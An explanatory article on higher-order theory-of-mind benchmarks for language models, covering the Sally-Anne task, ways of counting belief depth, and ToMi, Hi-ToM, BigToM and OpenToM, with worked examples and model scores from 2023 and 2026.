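# Higher-order theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models: how accuracy changes with belief depth and model size

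## Beliefs about beliefs and how they are tested

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. Since the early 1980s, developmental psychologists have tested it with short stories in which a character has a mistaken belief, and AI researchers have used those stories to test language models. A higher-order theory-of-mind benchmark is a collection of such stories with questions about beliefs about other beliefs, such as "Where does Ann think Bob thinks the pear is?" Researchers use the scores to estimate how many levels of nested belief a model can follow.

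### The Sally-Anne task

Most of the benchmarks are based on one story. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published an early version about a boy and his chocolate in 1983, and in 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it into the Sally-Anne task. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move.

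The question tests whether a child can track Sally's belief only if that belief is false. If Sally had stayed and watched the marble being moved, she would look in the box, and a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, without considering what Sally believes. In a false-belief question, the correct answer is what a character wrongly believes, so reporting the marble's actual location gives the wrong answer. Experimenters still use the version in which Sally watches as a control. The correct answer in this true-belief version is the box, so a respondent who always names the first container will fail it.

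Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) explains that these two questions show whether the child followed the story and make a lucky guess about Sally easier to spot.

Three-year-olds mostly fail false-belief tasks. *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017) points out that most of them show what psychologists call reality bias, which means they name the real location rather than guess between the two places. A group of such children scores well below chance, which is evidence that they are following a wrong rule.

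### A second layer

Perner and Wimmer tested beliefs about beliefs in children aged 5 to 10 in their 1985 study, *"John thinks that Mary thinks that ..."*. In the story as Nematzadeh and colleagues retell it, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them that he will stay there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he meets Mary and tells her too, without John's knowledge. The question is where John thinks Mary goes to get ice cream. The answer is the park, because John falsely believes that Mary still thinks the van is there, when she knows it has moved. Perner and Wimmer found that six- and seven-year-olds could answer correctly.

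The Sally-Anne story can be extended in the same way. Sally passes the window and sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, but Anne does not notice her. The child is then asked where Anne thinks Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, even though Sally knows the marble is in the box. A child who answers "the box" could be mistakenly reporting either where the marble is or where Sally thinks it is.

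Arslan and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a third location, as an earlier study had done. A girl moves her brother's chocolate from a drawer to a toy box while he watches through the window. Later, with both children out of the room, their mother moves it to the TV stand. Each depth of reasoning now leads to a different answer: the drawer for what the girl thinks her brother believes, the toy box for what he does believe, and the TV stand for where the chocolate is. Of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds, 17% were correct. Among the wrong answers, 65% named the toy box and 29% the TV stand, so most of the children who failed had left out one layer of belief. Tests for machines can also use a third location, though the early ones did not.

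Two stories with the same number of layers of belief can differ in difficulty. In *Desires and beliefs*, children between five and seven scored below chance on the ice-cream story. The older group did not score below chance on a story about a chocolate bar, which also tests understanding of a belief about a belief.

### Two ways of counting

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines the order of a question as the number of mental-state attributions needed to answer it. "Anne thinks that Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" contains two attributions, one nested inside the other, so it is second-order. "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" is first-order, and "The marble is in the basket" is zero-order. *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* illustrates the same progression with examples that start with a newspaper on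 a table and go up to Jack's belief about what Jessica knows.

The sentence about Anne is third-order under another convention. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention of the Imposing Memory Task, a psychological test that adults can generally handle up to the fifth order. This convention counts the respondent's own thought as the first mental state, as in "*I* think that Anne thinks that Sally thinks." Each order is therefore one higher than the nesting depth, so orders 2 to 6 in the paper's benchmark correspond to depths 1 to 5.

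Street and colleagues equate orders 0 to 4 in He and colleagues' numbering with orders 2 to 5 in their own, but the first range has five levels and the second has four. Adding one to each of He and colleagues' orders converts them to 1 to 5.

One scale of depth, taken from formal models of interacting agents, puts the ordinary Sally-Anne question at zero. Using this scale in *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) argue that people in real social life must first decide how deeply to think about each other, whereas the wording of a benchmark question already gives the depth. When the researchers asked models to name the order that a question required, GPT-4o was nearly perfect.

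Language-model benchmarks usually count nesting depth, and from here on "order" means nesting depth unless otherwise noted. The term "higher-order" is used less consistently. He et al. reserve it for the third order and above, while Nematzadeh et al. also apply it to the second. All of these counts are based on the wording of the question, and the story may require fewer separate steps.

### From children to programs

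The first machine tests of this kind grew out of bAbI, a set of toy reading tasks that researchers at Facebook released in the mid-2010s. A typical item states that Mary went to the bathroom and then travelled to the office, and asks where Mary is. A script generates the stories from a small grammar of people, objects and verbs, so they are easy to produce and control. None of the bAbI tasks involved beliefs. In 2017 Erin Grant, Aida Nematzadeh and Thomas Griffiths wrote Sally-Anne stories in the bAbI style, but they tested only first-order beliefs and counted a single correct answer as success.

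Nematzadeh and colleagues set out to repair both limits. Their script produces three kinds of story, all starting with Anne and Sally in the kitchen and the milk in the fridge. In the true-belief story Anne moves the milk to the pantry while Sally watches. In the false-belief story Sally leaves before the move. The second-order story goes on from there: Anne leaves too, and Sally comes back. All containers are transparent by rule, so Sally sees the milk in the pantry as she enters. Anne, who is gone, does not know that Sally has seen it. Four questions go with each kind of story, and these are the correct answers:

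| Question | True-belief story | False-belief story | Second-order false-belief story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look for the milk? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The two belief questions have different answers only in the last column. A program that treats every question about Anne as a question about Sally is therefore right on two of the three second-order items, and so is a program that always names the fridge. Both programs use shortcuts, which reach the right answer without the belief reasoning the question was meant to test. To guard against shortcuts, Nematzadeh and colleagues called a model successful only if its accuracy exceeded 95% across the whole suite.

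The four models tested were small neural networks with a separate memory, trained on 10,000 examples from the script. Such networks have little in common with present-day language models. All four scored 100% when a story contained one episode. When a story contained several, they scored 82.4% to 94.3%, and adding irrelevant sentences throughout the test stories lowered this to 76.8% to 88.6%.

Two side results matter more today than those scores. One of the networks often did better on the second-order question than on the first-order one, the reverse of the pattern in people. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that the answer key was the cause. Sally's answer changes between the two false-belief columns and Anne's does not, so the network had more to learn about Sally. When they deliberately made the key wrong so that Sally's answer stayed the same, the network's median accuracy rose to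 nearly 100% in every condition. They also found that shrinking a network's memory from 50 sentences to 10 raised its accuracy on the hardest question from 5.1% to 97.5%, because the earlier episodes no longer fit. Neither change made a network better at reasoning about Sally's beliefs. A difference between orders can come from the way a test is built, and this may be true of any later result by depth.

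The 2018 stories were also too predictable. In the published examples, the true-belief story has four sentences, the false-belief story five and the second-order story seven, so a program could identify the kind of story from its length without tracking who saw what. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (Le, Boureau and Nickel, 2019), which introduced the ToMi dataset, made the stories less predictable. Its generator tracks all the characters' beliefs as it writes a story, uses that record to determine which of the three kinds the story is, and rejects surplus stories until the kinds are equally common. ToMi also contains distractor sentences that link a character to a container but don't affect the answer. Later work by He and colleagues adopted these distractors and adapted from ToMi the idea of joint accuracy, a score that counts an answer as right only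 if all lower-order questions on the same story are also answered correctly.

ToMi tests beliefs only up to the second order. Each story has only two containers, by He and colleagues' count, so it is impossible to tell from a wrong answer which simpler question the respondent answered instead. ToMi still became a standard test, and in 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues used it to show that GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, performed well below humans.

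### What a score depends on

Chance level is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 50% on true/false statements and 25% on questions with four options. LaMDA, one of the Google models that Street and colleagues tested, answered "true" to every statement and so scored exactly 50%. Guessing can also work on open-ended questions, where the respondent has to name the location without being given options. If the story has two containers, a respondent who simply names one of them is right about half the time.

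The answer format also affects scores. *ToMChallenges* (2023) tested models on the same Sally-Anne stories in several formats. GPT-4 averaged 84% on open questions, 91% on multiple choice and 100% on true/false. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 68%, 82% and 65%, but 93% when it had to fill in a blank. Although those models are long out of date, the spread is a reason not to compare third-order scores from benchmarks that use different formats. A test can also ask for reasons. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), which compared 11 models with children aged 7 to 10, followed a version of the ice-cream question with "Why?"

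Model size is the number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, given in billions (B). Street and colleagues list two Google models, LaMDA at 35B and PaLM at 540B; OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4. The effect of size is hard to isolate because larger models often differ in training too. Flan-PaLM is the same size as PaLM but had additional training to follow instructions.

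Tests also vary in how the researcher prompts the model. With direct prompting the model answers immediately, while with chain-of-thought prompting the researcher asks it to write out its steps before answering. He and colleagues ran their questions both ways. A reasoning model produces long reasoning before answering even when the researcher doesn't ask for it, because its developers trained it to, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs).

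After ToMi, He and colleagues built Hi-ToM with the same generating script but added layers of belief. BigToM and OpenToM use stories written by language models, and FANToM uses conversations. Street and colleagues wrote the stories of MoToMQA by hand and left them out of their paper to keep them out of future training data. In *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), You, Wang and colleagues introduce the newest benchmark, HOPToM. They decided who would know what in each story before writing it, and they prefer open answers so that models cannot rely on the answer options.

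| Benchmark | Source of stories | Highest order (nesting depth) | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToM and ToM-easy (2018) | script | 2 | open, name of a location |
| ToMi (2019) | script | 2 | open, name of a location |
| BigToM | language model, from templates | 1 | multiple choice |
| OpenToM | language model | 2 | choice among fixed labels |
| FANToM | language model, conversations | 2 | open, multiple choice, lists and yes/no |
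| Hi-ToM | script | 4 | multiple choice |
| MoToMQA | written by hand | 5 (6 by its own count) | true/false |
| HOPToM | planned event structures, as narratives and dialogues | 5 | open, with a multiple-choice version |

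## Hi-ToM: generated stories up to the fourth order

A fourth-order question needs four people, one for each "thinks", as in "Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks the pear is?" ToMi's stories have fewer than three characters on average, so Hi-ToM keeps the same kind of story but gives each one five characters. Yinghui He and colleagues published the benchmark in December 2023 at a conference on language processing. Later papers cite it as Wu et al. because Yufan Wu is listed first in that version.

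### How the script writes a story

The script draws on lists of 30 rooms, 37 objects, 39 containers and 40 names. A story has one to three chapters, and each chapter is one round of an object-finding game. The script fills in the same template every time:

1. The characters enter a room, and a sentence states which container holds the object.
2. The characters take turns. At each turn the script decides at random whether the character moves the object to another container or leaves it alone. The character then walks out, and the next one takes a turn.
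3. In some chapters, characters make claims about where an object is once everyone has left the room. Everyone hears a public claim, while only one listener hears a private one. All the claims are meant to deceive.
4. The script adds distractor sentences, such as "Benjamin lost his watch" or, as in ToMi, "Isabella likes the red box".

Half of the stories contain at least one chapter with claims. Hi-ToM includes these claims partly to make guessing harder. In earlier datasets, the answer to a belief question was either the object's first location or its last, so a program could do well by choosing between the two. In Hi-ToM, a lying character can name a container that the object has never been in.

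Each story comes with five questions, one for each order from zero to four. For each order above zero, the script adds a randomly chosen character to the front of the previous question. If the first-order question is "Where does Emma think the pear is?", the second-order question might be "Where does Benjamin think Emma thinks the pear is?", and the third-order question puts someone else in front of Benjamin. The script finds the answers by tracking in a table what each character believes at each order. He et al. checked the stories, questions and answers by hand.

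The stories average 26 lines, compared with about 9 in ToMi, and mention more than seven containers on average. The release contains 120 stories with five different questions each, for a total of 600, and each question has one version for direct prompting and one for chain-of-thought prompting. The *Hi-ToM Dataset* page, which accompanies the files, sorts the stories into six groups by length and by whether the characters communicate. If the stories are spread evenly, each group has 20. A score for fourth-order questions on three-chapter stories with communication, for example, would then be based on 20 answers, and each answer would change the score by five percentage points.

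All the questions are multiple choice with 15 options, so chance level is about 6.7%, as *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes. A respondent can do much better than that without reasoning about beliefs, by guessing only among the containers the story mentions. He et al. describe the options as all the containers in the story, but the story in their printed sample mentions only three of the 15 options. A random guess among those three is right a third of the time. The pear story below mentions six containers, so guessing this way is right one time in six.

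### The rules about who believes whom

Once characters can lie, the story alone no longer settles what a listener believes. He and colleagues therefore attach a list of assumptions to every story, and the model reads it together with the question:

- A character sees everything that happens in a room until he or she leaves it.
- A character can infer what another one thinks only if the two have been in the same room or have communicated.
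- Characters tend to lie, and telling a lie does not change what the liar believes.
- A listener tends to believe a speaker who left the room later than the listener did. Everyone knows the order in which people left.
- Two people who talk in private know that nobody else hears them, and they know that everybody hears a public claim.

The trust rule exists because a person who stayed longer may have seen something newer, but it sits oddly with the warning that everyone tends to lie. A sensible adult who had read that warning might believe nobody, and would then get many of the questions wrong. So the stories with claims test both whether a model can follow nested beliefs and whether it will apply an artificial rule even though the rule seems unreasonable.

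He and colleagues also assume in their paper that speakers expect all their listeners to believe them. This assumption is missing from the list given to the models, as printed, and it conflicts with one that is on it.

### The pear story without the claims

Hi-ToM gives this one-chapter story as an example. Emma, Charlotte, Benjamin, Aiden and Isabella enter a workshop, where the pear is in the red treasure chest. Emma moves it to the blue suitcase and leaves. Charlotte leaves next, then Benjamin. Aiden moves the pear to the blue crate and leaves. Isabella, now alone, moves it back to the red treasure chest and leaves.

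If we set aside for now the two claims that follow, the first-order answers are simple, because each person believes that the pear is where it was when he or she walked out. Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin believe it is in the blue suitcase, Aiden believes it is in the blue crate, and Isabella believes it is in the red treasure chest, where it really is.

One second-order question is where Isabella thinks Aiden thinks the pear is. The answer is the blue crate, because she watched him put the pear there and leave, and she knows he didn't see her move it. The reverse question, where Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is, has the same answer for a different reason. Aiden left while the pear was in the crate and Isabella was standing next to it. He knows of no later move, so he thinks she believes it is still there.

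This holds for any chain of names. While everyone in the chain is in the room, they all see each move and see one another seeing it, so the answer to the nested question is the pear's current location. Once the first of them leaves, say Emma, nothing that happens afterwards can change the answer. Her own belief about the pear stops changing. The people named before her in the question either saw her go, and know that she missed whatever came next, or have since left and know even less. She learns nothing new about the people named after her, so she keeps assuming they believe what she thought they believed when she left.

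In a story without claims, then, the answer to a nested question is the place where the object was when the earliest leaver in the chain left. In symbols, if character $i$ leaves at time $t_i$ and $L(t)$ is the object's location at time $t$, the answer for a chain of $k$ people is

$$L(\min(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_k)).$$

The rule depends on a convention that few people would follow in real life. Hi-ToM treats Emma as certain that nobody has touched the pear since she left, even though she left four people alone with it in a game that consists of moving it and ought to be unsure where it is.

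Under this rule the order of the names doesn't matter, because the minimum is the same in any order. Greater depth also leaves fewer possible answers. Any four of the five people must include the first or the second to leave, so a fourth-order question about a single chapter has at most two possible answers. In the pear story, only one of the ten pairs of characters, Aiden and Isabella, gives the blue crate, and the other nine give the blue suitcase. Every group of three or four includes Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin, so all the third-order and fourth-order answers are the blue suitcase.

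Under this rule, adding a person to the chain can change the answer only if that person left before everyone already in it. If the names are all different and in random order, this happens half the time when a second name is added, a third of the time with a third name and a quarter of the time with a fourth. Even then, the answer stays the same unless someone moved the object between that person's departure and the next departure by someone in the chain. The fourth "thinks" in a question therefore often doesn't affect the answer, a problem that You and colleagues measured in an audit of the benchmark.

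### What Aiden's claim changes

After everyone has left, Aiden publicly claims that the pear is in the blue drawer, where it has never been. Emma then tells Isabella privately that the radish is in the red suitcase. The radish appears nowhere else in the story, so Emma's claim has no bearing on the pear.

Emma, Charlotte and Benjamin all left before Aiden, so they believe him and now think the pear is in the drawer. Isabella left after him, so she does not believe him. Aiden knows he is lying and still thinks the pear is in the crate. The table compares some of the answers with and without his claim.

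| Question | Without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the pear really? | red treasure chest | red treasure chest |
| Where does Emma (or Charlotte, or Benjamin) think it is? | blue suitcase | blue drawer |
| Where does Aiden think it is? | blue crate | blue crate |
| Where does Isabella think it is? | red treasure chest | red treasure chest |
| Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks it is? | blue crate | blue crate |
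| Where does Isabella think Emma thinks it is? | blue suitcase | blue drawer |
| Where does Emma think Isabella thinks it is? | blue suitcase | blue suitcase, on a strict reading |
| Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks it is? | blue crate | blue drawer or blue crate |
| Where does Isabella think Aiden thinks Benjamin thinks Emma thinks it is? | blue suitcase | blue drawer |

The order of the names now matters. Isabella knows that Emma heard the claim and that Emma left before Aiden, so she expects Emma to believe it, but Emma has no reason to expect Isabella to believe it.

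For the fourth-order question at the bottom of the table, everybody heard the claim and knows who left when. Isabella, Aiden and Benjamin therefore all agree that Emma thinks the object is in the drawer. The same is true of any question whose last name is Emma, Charlotte or Benjamin, whoever comes before. Although the claim makes the story harder to read, it makes this question easier to shorten, because a respondent can skip the first three names and check only whether the last person left before Aiden.

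Two rows of the table show gaps in the rules. If speakers expect all their listeners to believe them, Aiden thinks Isabella thinks the pear is in the drawer. But Aiden knows that Isabella left after him, so he should realise that she will not trust him, and he should still think she believes the pear is in the crate. The two assumptions give different answers to any question about what a speaker thinks is believed by a listener who left later, and a model given only the printed list has good grounds for answering with the crate.

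The other gap concerns what Emma thinks Isabella believes. No stated rule changes this, so on a strict reading Emma still thinks Isabella believes the pear is in the suitcase. But Emma has just accepted that the pear is in the drawer, on the grounds that Aiden was in the workshop after she left. Isabella was there with him, so if Aiden saw the pear in the drawer, Isabella probably did too, and Emma could work that out.

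A private claim changes fewer beliefs than a public one. In the paper's other full example, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah leave a hall in that order, and the carrot stays in the red basket until after Charlotte has left. Charlotte then publicly claims that it is in the green envelope, and Hannah privately tells Charlotte that it is in the blue container. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. The answer is the green envelope, because William left before Charlotte and so believes her public claim. Hannah left last, so Charlotte believes her private claim, but that claim cannot change what anyone thinks William believes, because he never heard it.

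By the same reasoning, any private claim can change the answer only if the speaker and the listener are the only people in the chain. Third-order and fourth-order questions that name a different person at each level always include someone else, so a private claim is another distractor in those questions.

### The scores in 2023

The first Hi-ToM tests, which He and colleagues ran in mid-2023, covered four models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from OpenAI, Claude-instant from Anthropic, and Guanaco, an open 65B-parameter model built on Meta's LLaMA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all five orders.

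| Model | Direct, all stories | Chain-of-thought, all stories | Direct, without / with claims | Chain-of-thought, without / with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 / 55.8 | 64.0 / 55.7 |
| Claude-instant | 45.7 | 46.3 | 49.3 / 42.0 | 52.3 / 40.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.5 | 35.5 | 28.7 / 26.3 | 35.7 / 35.3 |
| Guanaco 65B | 33.3 | 31.0 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 35.0 / 27.0 |

These averages include the order-zero question, on which GPT-4 was nearly perfect. If we round that score up to 100%, GPT-4 averaged between 48% and 50% on the four belief questions.

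In their appendix, He and colleagues describe GPT-4's accuracy as falling from near perfect at order zero to somewhat above 20% at order four. The other models also got worse with depth under chain-of-thought prompting, but Claude-instant and Guanaco did not under direct prompting. He and colleagues put both at around 50% at every order, which roughly fits Claude-instant's overall average but not Guanaco's, which is 33%. Claude-instant got only about half the questions right when asked where the object really is, so it had trouble following the story at all, and its errors on the fourth-order question are weak evidence about how it handles nested beliefs.

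Longer stories were harder too. In three-chapter stories, GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct container was the first or last mentioned. This would have inflated its score on the older datasets, where the answer was always one of the last two containers. In Hi-ToM the correct answers are spread fairly evenly through the story, with 19% to 29% in each quarter. GPT-4 also tended to repeat its first-order answer at higher orders.

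The deceptive claims lowered most of the scores in the table by a few points. He et al. also sorted the stories by number of claims and looked at GPT-4's joint accuracy, the stricter score that also requires the lower-order answers to be right. From no claims to four, it dropped by 32 points at the first order, 18.1 at the second, 16 at the third and 11 at the fourth. Joint accuracy is already low at the fourth order and has less room to fall, so the smaller drops do not mean that lies matter less in deeper questions.

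Some of the loss in accuracy may come from story length instead of deception, since the models did worse on longer stories anyway. In both printed examples, a chapter has two claims, one public and one private. If that is typical, a story with four claims has at least two chapters, while a story with none may have only one.

Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 8 points but made little difference to the other three models: GPT-4 gained 1.8 points, Claude-instant gained 0.7 and Guanaco lost 2.3. With 600 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about two points, so GPT-4's gain could be noise. On the stories with claims, three of the four models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting, some only slightly. The Hi-ToM paper suggests that each extra step gives a deceptive claim another chance to mislead the model, and that one error carries through the rest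 of the reasoning.

A simpler possible explanation for the small gains is the wording of the prompt. The printed sample includes instructions to think step by step, but also to "Provide the answer first, and then explain it." A language model generates text in order, so if it follows this prompt, the written reasoning comes too late to affect the answer. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence about whether written reasoning helps with nested beliefs.

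### Joint accuracy and errors that add up

Hi-ToM reports that joint accuracy fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four. The paper uses this measure because each question contains the one below it, so a model that gets the fourth-order question right but the second-order question wrong was probably lucky.

However, joint accuracy cannot rise with order, because each order adds a question that the model must answer correctly. A story counts at the third order if the model answers the questions of orders zero to three correctly, and at the fourth only if it also answers the fourth-order question correctly.

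Joint accuracy can fall quickly even if depth has no effect. Suppose a respondent is right 46% of the time at every order, about the average of Claude-instant with direct prompting, and its errors are independent. Its joint accuracy would be 46% at order zero, 21% at the first order, 10% at the second, 4% at the third and 2% at the fourth, even though it finds fourth-order questions no harder than factual ones. A fall in joint accuracy is therefore evidence that depth matters only if ordinary accuracy also falls, as it did for GPT-4.

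The simplest model of why ordinary accuracy would fall assumes that a question of order $k$ takes $k$ steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, and that one failed step spoils the answer. Accuracy is then $p^k$. With $p = 0.8$, a language model gets 80% of first-order questions right, 64% of second-order, 51% of third-order and 41% of fourth-order questions. Its accuracy falls only because higher-order questions have more steps at which it can fail.

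This can be compared with GPT-4 by setting $p = 0.73$, which makes the average over the five orders match GPT-4's overall score of 58% to 60%. The last column of the table shows an alternative with no theoretical basis, a straight line from 100% down to 20%.

| Order | $p^k$ with $p = 0.73$ | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 80% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% |
| 3 | 39% | 40% |
| 4 | 28% | 20% |
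| Average | 59% | 60% |

The compounding model predicts 28% at the fourth order, which is consistent with GPT-4's score of above 20%. The straight line fits about as well, so the overall score and the scores at the lowest and highest orders are not enough to distinguish steady compounding from some other kind of decline.

Joint accuracy gives a little more evidence about whether GPT-4 built its deeper answers on its earlier ones. If it had solved the innermost question once and built each deeper answer on that, it would have been right at the fourth order only when it was right at all the others, so its fourth-order joint accuracy would have equalled its ordinary accuracy, 28% in this model. If it had worked out every question afresh, with independent errors, its joint accuracy would have been the product of the five accuracies, about 4%. He and colleagues report joint accuracy "near zero",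 which is closer to 4%. Their procedure would also suggest this result, because the number of prompts they report, judging by the token counts, works out at one per question, so GPT-4 could not reuse an earlier answer.

The weakest part of the model is the assumption that a question of order $k$ takes $k$ steps. Under the earliest-leaver rule, a respondent can answer a fourth-order question in a story without claims by finding which of four people left first and where the object was then. A respondent who skips a name will often still choose the right container, so the error doesn't lower the score. The value of 0.73 describes GPT-4's score on this set of questions rather than how reliably it takes one person's perspective.

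### The scores in 2026

You et al. ran four recent models on all 600 questions with chain-of-thought prompting and published the results in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 80.3%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 79.8%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 70.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 62.5%. The half-point difference between the top two is well within sampling error. GPT-4 scored 59.9% with chain-of-thought prompting in 2023, about 20 points below GPT-6 Sol and less than three below DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

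In a further test, You and colleagues asked the same models only to turn each story into a record of who saw or heard what, and who knew about it. An ordinary program then worked out the answers from the records. Accuracy rose to 87.6% for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but only to 82.4% for GPT-6 Sol and 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. Evidently, DeepSeek-V4-Pro could extract most of what it needed from the stories and lost points when it had to apply the rules itself. Probably no method can get a perfect score, because the two released copies of a question list different correct answers in 138 of the 600 cases.

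How these models do at each order is less clear. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* says performance on Hi-ToM falls systematically with order, but it reports only overall accuracy for the benchmark. You and colleagues also give only overall scores for Hi-ToM, and a search in October 2026 found no accuracy by order for any current model.

Very different accuracies at each order can produce the same overall score. If GPT-6 Sol's errors compound as in the simple model, its overall score of 80.3% corresponds to $p = 0.89$ and to 63% accuracy at the fourth order. It would also score 80.3% if it answered every question up to the third order correctly and fewer than 2% of the fourth-order questions.

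## BigToM and OpenToM: stories written by language models

Scripted stories all have much the same plot, in which one character moves an object and another doesn't see it happen. BigToM and OpenToM keep the logic of the false-belief task but use a language model to write the story, so characters can be wrong about an oyster, the weather or each other's tastes. BigToM asks only first-order questions, so it measures the breadth of a model's inferences about one person and can't show how accuracy changes with belief depth. OpenToM's questions go no higher than second order.

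### BigToM's causal template

In everyday psychology, what people perceive shapes what they believe, and their beliefs and desires together lead them to act. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, turned this chain of causes into a template with a slot for each link. GPT-4 filled each slot with one sentence, after reading three finished examples. One of its stories is about Mei, a pearl diver in a Japanese village:

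- Desire: Mei wants a perfect pearl for her grandmother's birthday.
- Percept: she spots an oyster that looks the right size and age to hold one.
- Belief: she believes that it holds a pearl.
- Event: an octopus opens the oyster, which is empty, and swims away.
- Awareness: Mei notices the octopus opening the oyster, or she does not.
- Action: Mei looks for another oyster, or she dives down to collect this one.

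A program then joins some of these sentences into a story, and the respondent has to infer what is left out. In a forward belief question, the story includes the awareness sentence, and the respondent has to infer what Mei believes. A forward action question uses the same story, but the respondent has to predict what she will do, which requires inferring her belief first. In a backward belief question, the story includes Mei's action but not the awareness sentence, and the respondent has to infer her belief from what she does.

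| Question | True-belief version | Correct answer | False-belief version | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief: what does Mei believe? | she notices the octopus | the oyster is empty | she does not notice it | the oyster holds a pearl |
| Forward action: what will Mei do? | she notices the octopus | look for another oyster | she does not notice it | dive for this one |
| Backward belief: what does Mei believe? | she looks for another oyster | the oyster is empty | she dives for this one | the oyster holds a pearl |

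In symbols, let $p$ be what Mei perceives, $b$ her belief, $d$ her desire and $a$ her action. Forward belief asks for $P(b \mid p)$. Forward action adds a step, because the respondent has to consider each belief she might hold:

$$P(a \mid p, d) = \sum_b P(a \mid b, d)\,P(b \mid p).$$

Backward belief reverses the direction, which takes Bayes' rule:

$$P(b \mid a, d) \propto P(a \mid b, d) \sum_p P(b \mid p)\,P(p).$$

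The term $P(p)$ makes this question harder. The story doesn't establish whether Mei saw the octopus, so respondents have to estimate how likely that was.

GPT-4 filled 200 templates, each of which produces 25 items, for a total of 5,000. The three question types, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version, make six items. Each of the six also has a control version that replaces the octopus with an event that changes nothing, such as a school of fish swimming past, which makes 12. Each of the 12 can include or omit the sentence stating Mei's earlier belief, which makes 24. The 25th item asks what she believed at the start.

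### How the models of 2023 did

Gandhi and colleagues count a false-belief answer as a success only if the model also gets the true-belief version right. Otherwise, a model that overlooked the octopus would score well on false beliefs. Random guessing between the two options gets both versions right 25% of the time. The table gives the percentage of stories on which each model got both versions right with direct prompting, first without and then with the sentence stating the earlier belief.

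| Model | Forward belief | Forward action | Backward belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97 / 90 | 79 / 90 | 40 / 40 |
| Claude 1.3 | 81 / 59 | 27 / 42 | 33 / 15 |
| Claude 2 | 68 / 52 | 34 / 47 | 39 / 24 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65 / 25 | 25 / 29 | 24 / 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 / 31 | 17 / 20 | 18 / 7 |
| LLaMA 65B | 51 / 41 | 45 / 46 | 40 / 34 |

The sentence about the earlier belief lowered every model's score on forward belief questions, although it saves an inference and so should make the task easier. With it, text-davinci-003 fell from 82% to 27% on the true-belief version and rose from 82% to 98% on the false-belief version, as would happen if the model mostly repeated the belief it had just read. When the event changed nothing, the same model got at least 98% of the pairs right, so it could follow the stories well enough.

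On forward action questions, the errors went in the opposite direction. When the stories left out the sentence about the character's earlier belief, GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted the right action in 97% of true-belief stories but only 19% of false-belief ones. In the false-belief stories, it usually predicted what the character would do if he or she knew the facts. The models were better at identifying a false belief than at predicting what a person who held it would do. When asked directly what the character believed in the same false-belief stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 69% of the time. Claude 2 scored 75% on belief and 36% on action, and even GPT-4 dropped from 98% to 81%.

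For the human baseline, 20 online participants answered the version with the earlier belief stated. On backward belief questions, they were right 82% of the time in the true-belief condition and 72% in the false-belief condition, compared with 62% and 77% for GPT-4. GPT-4 came close to the participants on forward belief questions and matched or slightly exceeded them on forward action questions.

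The participants had first seen a worked example, but GPT-4 had not. When GPT-4 was given one with written-out reasoning, its accuracy on backward belief rose to 81% and 85%, a higher average than the participants'. Gandhi and colleagues warn that this may not reflect better theory of mind, since copying the example's pattern is usually enough to solve the task.

GPT-4 wrote the BigToM stories and also scored highest on them, so it may have had an advantage on its own writing. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write 750 items from 30 templates of its own. Neither model did better on its own stories. GPT-4 scored 86% on both sets, while Claude 2 scored 68% on its own set and 71% on GPT-4's.

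### OpenToM's characters with motives

The stories in ToMi and Hi-ToM don't explain why characters move objects. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gave each story two characters, a mover and an observer, and established a motive for the move before generating the prose. It took the object and its first location from ToMi, and chose at random whether each character likes or hates the object and what each thinks the other feels about it. The mover is considerate, inconsiderate or "negativistic", which means the mover wants to annoy the observer. GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed three actions, each with a matching intention, and picked the one that best fitted the mover's personality. It then turned the plot into a story of about 200 words.

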